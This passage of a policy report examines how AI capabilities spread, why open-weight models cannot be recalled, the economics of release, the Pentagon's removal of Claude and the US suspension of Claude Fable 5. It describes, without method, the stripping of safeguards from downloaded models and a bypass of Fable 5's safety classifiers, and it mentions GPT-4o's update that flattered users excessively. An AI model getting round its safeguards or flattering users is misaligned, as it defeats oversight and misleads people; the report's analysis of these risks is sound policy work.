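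The gap between open and closed models also seems to be wider on longer tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks, but only a model from nearly seven months earlier on simulated company networks. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested only a few networks.

AISI measured the cyber lag at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July. Epoch AI's October figure might mean that it has widened again, but the two organisations use different tests. Closed models improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results didn't show whether open models would match that improvement. Kimi K3 partly matched it, completing a simulated network called The Last Ones about three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did so in April. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed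 models in the comparison succeeded in six or seven.

The spread of biological capabilities is harder to assess. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't measure a capability lag. Some specialised biological models could spread faster than general ones because they need less computing to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did.

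### What slows the spread

A lack of chips is probably the main obstacle for developers trying to catch up. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need ten months for a training run that takes the leader one month, all else being equal. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, and China is behind in making its own. American companies are building data centres that will each contain millions of AI chips, so Epoch AI thinks the difference in computing power could grow in the near term.

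Chinese developers can partly get round the export controls by renting computing through the cloud or smuggling in chips. Still, a lag of only months despite such a large difference in computing suggests that copying and efficient engineering make up for much of the difference. That may not last, though, and Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

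A developer that knows a method still has to make it work. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Even a rival with the complete recipe might need three months to train the model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Good data is expensive too, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, including on simulated environments for training models on tasks. The leading companies can also pay more for skilled people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. But researchers change jobs and take what they know to their new employers.

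Running a finished model is much easier than training one. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. AISI's longest attempts to break into a simulated network cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. A chip shortage therefore delays other developers much more than it delays people who want to use a published model. Some of those people don't need a data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

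## Can an open-weight model be recalled?

The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but the copies people already have keep working without the developer's permission or knowledge. Governments and companies can still influence how people use those copies, mainly through the computers, websites and businesses that users depend on.

### How easily people can copy a model

The largest open models are about 1 terabyte, according to Peter Barnett, so one would fit on a portable drive. The exact size depends on how precisely the file stores each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the weights. Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each and about 0.55 terabytes at half a byte each. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists downloads of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes. The smallest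 takes less than an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second.

Every copy of the model's weights works as well as the original, and nobody keeps a register of copies. A download site may record how many times people downloaded the file, but not how many of them passed it on.

A recall would also have to be almost perfect, because one remaining copy of a model can be used to make thousands more. A carmaker that recalls 99.9% of its faulty cars has nearly solved the problem, since the remaining cars don't multiply. Suppose 10,000 people have a model and each has a 99.9% chance of deleting it when asked, independently of the others. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

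Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might be able to prevent further spread, but it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Deletion is hard to verify even when the developer never published the model. Suppose one government orders a company to destroy a model and a rival government wants proof. Inspectors could watch the company wipe its disks, but they couldn't rule out a copy elsewhere.

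Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and explains that ordinary training makes it harder. Developers run many copies of the weights on different chips and save many checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model during training. Even a tamper-proof log might miss a copy, because someone could extract the weights through a side channel (a physical trace such as a chip's power use). The developer could do this more easily than any outsider.

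Governments would have to monitor use instead. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett would want authorities to monitor its inference and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out. This monitoring could still fail if somebody had copied the weights before it began.

For most existing hosted models, it matters less that deletion can't be proven. If a company withdraws its flaw-finding model, customers can no longer use it, even if the company secretly keeps the model file. That would not reassure a rival state worried about the company's internal use, though.

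### How much computing does misuse need?

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral, a French AI company, trained its open-weight model Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia chips over roughly two months. Running such a model mainly requires enough chip memory to hold the weights. Eight 80-gigabyte chips could just hold the smallest version of Ergo, and a few more would provide working space. Some models need much less. Commey notes that the larger version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

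Barnett concludes that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using a released model if it can run on a small cluster that nobody monitors. To prevent this, governments would have to track even small groups of AI chips and be able to either detect forbidden work on them or verify that they ran only approved models.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are more optimistic. They acknowledge that open weights make a model harder to shut down, but argue that publishing them doesn't by itself spread the capability on a large scale. Running a model at scale takes specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres and cost more than most people or organisations can afford. Authorities can find these data centres and restrict access to them.

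These positions are compatible, because Barnett is asking whether anyone can run the model at all, and Kryś and colleagues are asking how many people can. Suppose a cluster of 12 chips can serve 100 people at once. A service for a million simultaneous users would need 120,000 chips, which would be hard to hide. A gang of ten hackers would need only one cluster. Restrictions on computing could therefore keep a banned open-weight model from becoming a mass-market product, but they would do much less to stop a few people from using it to find flaws in software. Barnett's warning is also mainly about future models that could cause a catastrophe or help build a model that could. The paper's proposal would let people continue to run existing systems.

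The restrictions on large-scale use could weaken too. Kryś and colleagues describe peer-to-peer networks, in which many people's computers share the work without a central operator. Volunteers for the scientific project Folding@home pooled about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, though its calculations were very different from running a language model. In July 2025 no AI training network was fully decentralised, but developers were working on decentralised inference as well as training. If decentralised inference became practical, governments might have no single operator they could order to stop.

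Barnett suggests keeping chips easier to track by selling fewer of them directly to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing through the cloud. New chips could also be designed to work only if they report their location. Both measures would work better if adopted before millions more chips are in private hands.

### Websites, licences and the law

Download sites are the easiest place to intervene. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, hosts the weights of both Ergo and Large 4 and could remove either one. It could also block re-uploads by comparing each new file's digital fingerprint with the banned model's. But even a small change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, and people can share files through other sites or directly. Removal would mostly stop newcomers and casual users.

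Cloud companies can refuse to offer a model or ban it in their terms of service. They have less control over customers who rent bare machines and install their own software, because the company may not know what is running. Privacy protections can also limit oversight. TrustList says Amazon's own hosted version of Ergo retains no customer data. Amazon could still filter requests as they arrive, but it would have no records to search if the police later asked about a customer.

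App stores can remove an app that uses a banned model. That would affect people who want a convenient chatbot on their phones, but not anyone running the weights on their own computer.

Amazon and Mistral both wrote their own licences for these models. The owner of a model can sue a company that breaks its licence, but first has to find out about the breach. Governments can also fine businesses that use a banned model or make them liable for the damage it causes. A bank would probably comply, because it has money to lose, regulators who can inspect it and customers who may ask what software it uses. An anonymous criminal has much less reason to comply. These measures could therefore end most commercial use of a model but leave some of the most worrying uses in place.

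Hardware can also limit who uses a model, at least for a while. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it was unclear how easily other organisations could run it at first. But once somebody has adapted a model to common chips and published the software, everyone else can use it.

### Safeguards inside a downloaded model

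People with the right skills can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Researchers have tried to make this harder, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less of it to reveal. As of 2026, they don't seem to have solved the problem, and Commey still assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the default safeguards of any open-weight release.

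Removable safeguards are still useful against people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three sets of test prompts, compared with 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures are for the models as published, so they are a reasonable guide to what a casual user would experience but not to what a capable attacker could do.

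Testing a model after deliberately trying to undo its safeguards is more informative for a release decision than testing it with them intact. If the altered model can't do serious harm, the developer doesn't have to rely on the safeguards surviving. According to Commey, OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way before publishing it.

### The case for publishing anyway

Many customers want a model that nobody can take away. Amazon (2026) says its customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that they particularly wanted an open-weight model from an American provider. A hospital could use one without sending patient records to an AI company, and a small firm could keep its software working if the developer raised prices or closed down. These users are protected from losing a useful model because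 open-weight models are hard to withdraw, which also makes dangerous ones hard to stop.

Open weights can also increase competition. Commey cites Meta's claim that developers could run its Llama 3.1 model on their own machines at about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Meta acknowledged that it benefits when its models are widely adopted. Researchers benefit too, because they can examine and modify the model itself instead of only sending it questions.

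Supporters also argue that open weights help defenders. In a testimonial on Mistral's website, the consultancy Booz Allen says Large 4 found vulnerabilities in source code at a rate comparable to other leading cyber models, and that running the model locally suits clients with strict rules about where their data can go. A testimonial published by the seller is weak evidence of performance, but the need for local use is plausible. Commey cautions that giving more people access improves security only if they use the model and fix what it finds.

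The case against releasing open-weight models is that people can misuse them and the publisher can't recall them. If burglars use one to plan break-ins, its publisher may never find out and has no accounts to close, and a safer new version won't replace the old one on their computers. According to Commey's summary, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the harms of open models to two features, customisability and weak monitoring. A developer therefore can't easily remove the risk while keeping the privacy and flexibility.

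### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that people should judge an open model's risk against what is already available. The marginal risk of a release is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If criminals would carry out 100 successful attacks a year with existing tools, and 104 with a new model also available, the marginal risk is four attacks a year, even if they used the new model in 50 of the 104.

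By this standard, publishing Large 4 probably did little to make the ability to find software flaws more widely available. Mistral reports that the model scored 51% on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing such flaws, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was already open-weight, scored 57%. But a single score doesn't rule out some kind of flaw that only Large 4 can find.

Marginal risk also differs between users. Commey expresses the capability that a release adds for a group as

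added capability = q × (1 − a)

where q is how useful the model is to the group and a is the chance that the group would have had an adequate substitute by a given date anyway. Suppose a state's hackers have a 90% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, and amateur criminals have a 10% chance. The release then adds 0.1q for the state and 0.9q for the amateurs. The same reasoning applies to defenders. A well-funded bank may already have a similar tool, while the volunteers who maintain a small piece of free software may not. Commey uses this idea in a larger model that compares ways of releasing AI.

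Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide a large overall increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the expected harm by 5% over the previous level, the total rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although every developer could accurately say that its own model added little. Because nobody can recall the earlier models, the risk stays at the higher level even if their developers regret releasing them. The first open-weight model with a dangerous ability that people can't easily get elsewhere therefore deserves the most scrutiny. Marginal risk gives little reason to hold back the tenth model with that ability, even if publishing the first was a mistake.

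### Checks before publication

A developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is before publishing it. Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities, according to Franzen. The company kept training the model during that time. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the extra training raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores. Mistral says the score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%. Any testers who used only the original preview would therefore have assessed a weaker model than the one Mistral published, though the company may have given testers later versions too.

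China is considering government control at this stage. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or need a licence to export. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, explains how the draft would apply to AI.

| What a Chinese company wants to export or offer abroad | Treatment in the draft |
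|---|---|
| AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code | Banned |
| AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws | Licence required |
| AI technology released as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| A restricted model installed on a customer's servers abroad | Licence required |
| A restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence |
| Access to a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the rules |
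| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the rules |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that, besides malicious code, the bans would cover the core technologies of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. The near-automatic licences presumably apply only to restricted technologies, since a company can't get a licence for a banned one.

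China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public, which is practical because nobody can recall it. They also leave out hosted access, which makes some sense because the Chinese provider keeps the weights and can cut off a foreign customer. But the draft is surprisingly lenient about new open-weight releases, which are harder to reverse than an installation on one customer's servers. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development and that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reports them. The rules might give Beijing notice of most releases and a chance to stop a few.

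The draft has caused little visible delay so far. Comments were due by 15 November, and exporters have to register listed technologies until final rules take effect, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, that within a week of the announcement DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's answers to reporters.

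Beijing could still tighten its controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks, begun in June 2026, on options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Even the strictest option would leave existing downloads in use, and developers elsewhere could keep publishing. In Amazon's comparison, Ergo trailed China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on eight of the nine public benchmarks but beat it on all three of Amazon's private tests. If China stopped publishing its best models, people abroad might get somewhat weaker new ones, but they could still choose among trillion-parameter models to download.

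## What economic pressure pushes AI into use and keeps it there?

A company that holds back a finished AI model gives up sales and may lose a lot of money. This pressure to release falls mainly on developers and their investors, before any customer depends on the model. Withdrawing a model already in use also gives up sales, and it disrupts customers who have built their work around the model. The pressure to keep it available comes largely from these users and tends to grow as they use it more. They may be angry about losing an old model even when retiring it saves the developer money.

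### Revenue, investment and competition

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rise to demand for newer models and business products, so a release can bring in money within months. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. Including $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which the adjusted figure leaves out, the third-quarter loss was about $1.35 per dollar.

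Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the same quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic includes sales made by its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

A company with losses on this scale can't recover the cost of training a finished model by holding it back. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and would earn $200 million a month after running costs. The company has spent that $1 billion whether or not it releases the model, so a three-month delay just costs it another $600 million in earnings. If a rival is six months from releasing an equivalent model, the delay also halves the time the company would have had the market to itself.

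Past spending adds pressure to deploy AI because investors put in the money expecting growth, even though the decision to deploy can change only future costs and income. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which has sharpened their rivalry. OpenAI began showing advertisements in its chatbot in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once described them as a last resort. Advertisements are not a dangerous capability, but the change suggests how far a need for income can weaken a company's earlier reluctance.

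Competition makes waiting even more expensive. Anthropic has led in sales to businesses, largely through its coding tools, and OpenAI has cut prices to catch up. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter. If either company withheld a better coding model for six months, some of its customers would probably move to the other.

### A two-company example

A hypothetical example shows why two companies might both release a model even though both would earn more by waiting. Each has a finished model and must choose whether to release it now. If both wait, they keep selling their current products, avoid a price war and have time for testing. If only one releases, it wins customers from the other. If both release, neither gains an advantage and both lose the benefits of waiting.

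| | Company B holds back | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 14 |
| **Company A releases** | A gets 14, B gets 3 | A gets 6, B gets 6 |

A does better by releasing, whether B holds back (14 instead of 10) or releases (6 instead of 3), and the same is true for B. So both release and get 6 each, though each would have got 10 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

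If a regulator reliably charges 5 to any company that releases, holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Releasing alone brings 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 10 from holding back when the rival also does, and releasing alongside the rival brings 6 − 5 = 1, less than the 3 from holding back while the rival releases.

The penalty has to be more than 4 to have this effect, because 4 is the most a company can gain by releasing. How reliably the regulator enforces the penalty matters as much as its size. If the regulator catches only 70% of releases, a penalty of 5 averages 3.5 per release, and a company would still release if it expected its rival to wait. The regulator could make up for weak enforcement by setting a higher penalty, if the company could pay it.

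Real companies also care about their reputation, which the table leaves out. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its model Claude without restrictions, and OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours, much as in the example. But O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, report that more than a million people a day then signed up for Claude, many of them siding with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". So a company that holds back can win some customers while losing others.

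Legal liability works like the regulator's penalty if a company expects to pay for the harm its model does. Needing expensive safeguards before release can also reduce what a developer gains from being early. The table counts only the companies' own results, leaving out people whom a rushed release might harm and customers who would benefit from having the model sooner.

Companies also compete with the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, after which both always release. Let w be the weight a company gives to next year's income relative to this year's. Holding back for good is worth 10 / (1 − w), and releasing first is worth 14 + 6w / (1 − w). Holding back is better when w is above 0.5, so two patient companies could keep holding back without a regulator. If the rival took an extra year to notice the release, w would have to be above about 0.71. Secret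 internal deployment therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, as do new competitors who never took part in it. This is why proposals for joint restraint usually include some form of checking.

### Switching costs and lock-in

Once customers use a system, the cost of switching helps keep it in place. The economic historian Paul David made the standard argument in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), about the layout of English-language keyboards. Typists learned the layout that most machines had, and employers bought machines that suited the typists they could hire, so each choice reinforced the other. Retraining typists was expensive and changing the keys was easy, so manufacturers built machines with the layout typists already knew.

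Brian Arthur, an economist, gave the idea a mathematical form in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a simple version, a technology is worth

value = a + r × n

to a user, where a is how well it suits that user, n is the number of people who already use it, and r is how much each of them adds, for instance by making trained staff and spare parts easier to find. Suppose someone prefers technology B to technology A by 10 points, and every thousand existing users add 1 point. Once A is more than 10,000 users ahead, even that person chooses A. From then on everyone does, and A's lead can only grow. Whichever technology happened to attract more of the early users can win this way, whether or not it is the better one.

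Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the evidence that the main rival layout was better was weak, and that some of it came from tests involving the layout's inventor. If they are right, the market didn't get stuck with a bad keyboard. But people would still have to pay to switch, which is enough to make a technology hard to withdraw.

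AI models are unusual because switching between them is easy in some ways. Most models accept instructions in ordinary language, and software can send the same request to any of several providers. Other things a firm has built up carry over less well, including instructions tuned to one model, automated sequences of tasks, security approvals and the staff's knowledge of when to distrust an answer. A customer could therefore be only loosely tied to one supplier but still come to depend heavily on having some AI model.

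### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In March 2026 the American defence department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within six months. The department had come to rely on this one model, so the order tested how strong such ties are.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a later dispute over Anthropic's terms, which forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the military used the model, so the limits existed only in the contract. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful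 uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency powers to force it to comply. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as dangerous and the second as essential. Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic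 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department said it worried that Anthropic might stop the software from working. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, cited the company's ability to change the model and its safeguards. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote off switch.

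The department always meant to keep the capability. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider. In the meantime, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and in March Air Force Times described how deeply the military had built it into its work. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets, used instructions and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. To stop using Claude, Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were doing the work by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose the agents they had built.

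When the Pentagon moved to replace Claude, installing a different model was easier than getting it approved. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called the exchange simple, but each replacement also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would miss its successor's different mistakes. The department's chief AI officer said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies software security to the government, estimated that certifying a replacement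 for an existing system takes 12 to 18 months.

Many users did not want to switch. Some told Air Force Times that Claude was better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the change and kept building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Waiting was reasonable for a single office. If moving a system cost $1 million and there was a 40% chance of a settlement, waiting would save $400,000 on average, minus any penalty for finishing late. An order is therefore harder to carry out when people expect the government to reverse it.

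The move still took about seven months, much less than the longest estimate. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had moved "months ago", Michael said (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, according to iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). The same article relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. A few days later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

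Both men had reasons to call the change painless, because Michael had driven it and Palantir sells the software involved. Michael even said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is weak evidence about the models, since the official blamed the government's unclassified platform, which doesn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email.

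Several things probably made the move faster than Saunders estimated. The order came from the top, and one official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. Replacements were available immediately. Kahn had described Claude as sitting on top of existing software, more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself, so there was less to rebuild than if it had been running the underlying systems. Lockheed Martin, a large military contractor, expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single provider.

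Courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a designation under one law, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that restricted models might shut down during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law didn't cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

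On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. A win for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily bring Claude back, since even Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

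The removal shows that a determined organisation can change its AI supplier in months, even during a war, but it is poor evidence that the organisation could stop using AI altogether. The military now has models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones, and Michael considers it a mistake to have relied on one model. Having several will make it easier to drop any one of them, but it will also give more people tools they would miss if an order ever banned all the models.

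### GPT-4o's withdrawal and return

Individual users can also resist the withdrawal of a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users complained that it was colder and that they had lost something like a friend or a creative partner. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. Within about a week, paying customers could choose the old model again.

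OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in February 2026, after two weeks' notice, and some of them protested again. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, that would be several hundred thousand people. The share was low partly because OpenAI had made newer models the default and limited GPT-4o to subscribers. Still, the six-month delay seems to have helped. Most people had time to get used to a substitute, and this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

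One concern about GPT-4o had been users' attachment to it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made the model flatter users excessively, and few people protested. The update was too new for many people to have grown fond of it.

### When companies drop AI products

Commercial pressure can also lead companies to abandon AI systems that cost too much. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand the service. The year before, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California had suspended Cruise's permits. Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, stayed in business.

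Lawsuits can make a popular feature too risky to keep. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would stop recognising faces in users' photos and delete more than a billion face templates. A court had approved a $650 million settlement over the feature earlier that year. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025 after families sued over the deaths of teenagers. It kept the service running for adults.

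Public hostility had a similar effect on sales of face recognition to the police. During the protests after the killing of George Floyd in 2020, IBM left the general face-recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its system, at first for a year and then indefinitely. Neither company got much of its income from the product. Police forces could still buy face recognition from companies that specialized in it, such as Clearview AI.

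These cases suggest that a company gives up an AI product most readily when the product loses money, exposes it to large legal claims or brings in little of its revenue. Chatbots and coding tools expose OpenAI and Anthropic to lawsuits too, but they are most of what the two companies sell. Companies also sometimes reverse a decision to withdraw. In 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, began testing face recognition again, this time to catch fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

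## Who can order a running AI system to stop, and what happened when they did?

Companies usually decide when to withdraw their AI models, but in June 2026 the American government made Anthropic take two models offline in less than five hours. It used export controls, which exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system that is already running. A few other countries have such powers, at least on paper.

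### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

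Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

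The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 pm. Its other models stayed available.

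The government's main reason was that the bypass could help attackers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading, according to a Politico report relayed by the privacy association IAPP. Another official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). If so, officials intended a delay from the start. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, the suspicion that an organisation linked to China had used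 Mythos.

Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, complaining that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and said the flaws exposed were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models. It also said no tester had found a method that unlocked the model's dangerous abilities in general. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading company could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and open process set out in law.

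Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Ten days later the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

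Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to report serious bypasses quickly.

### What the suspension kept from attackers

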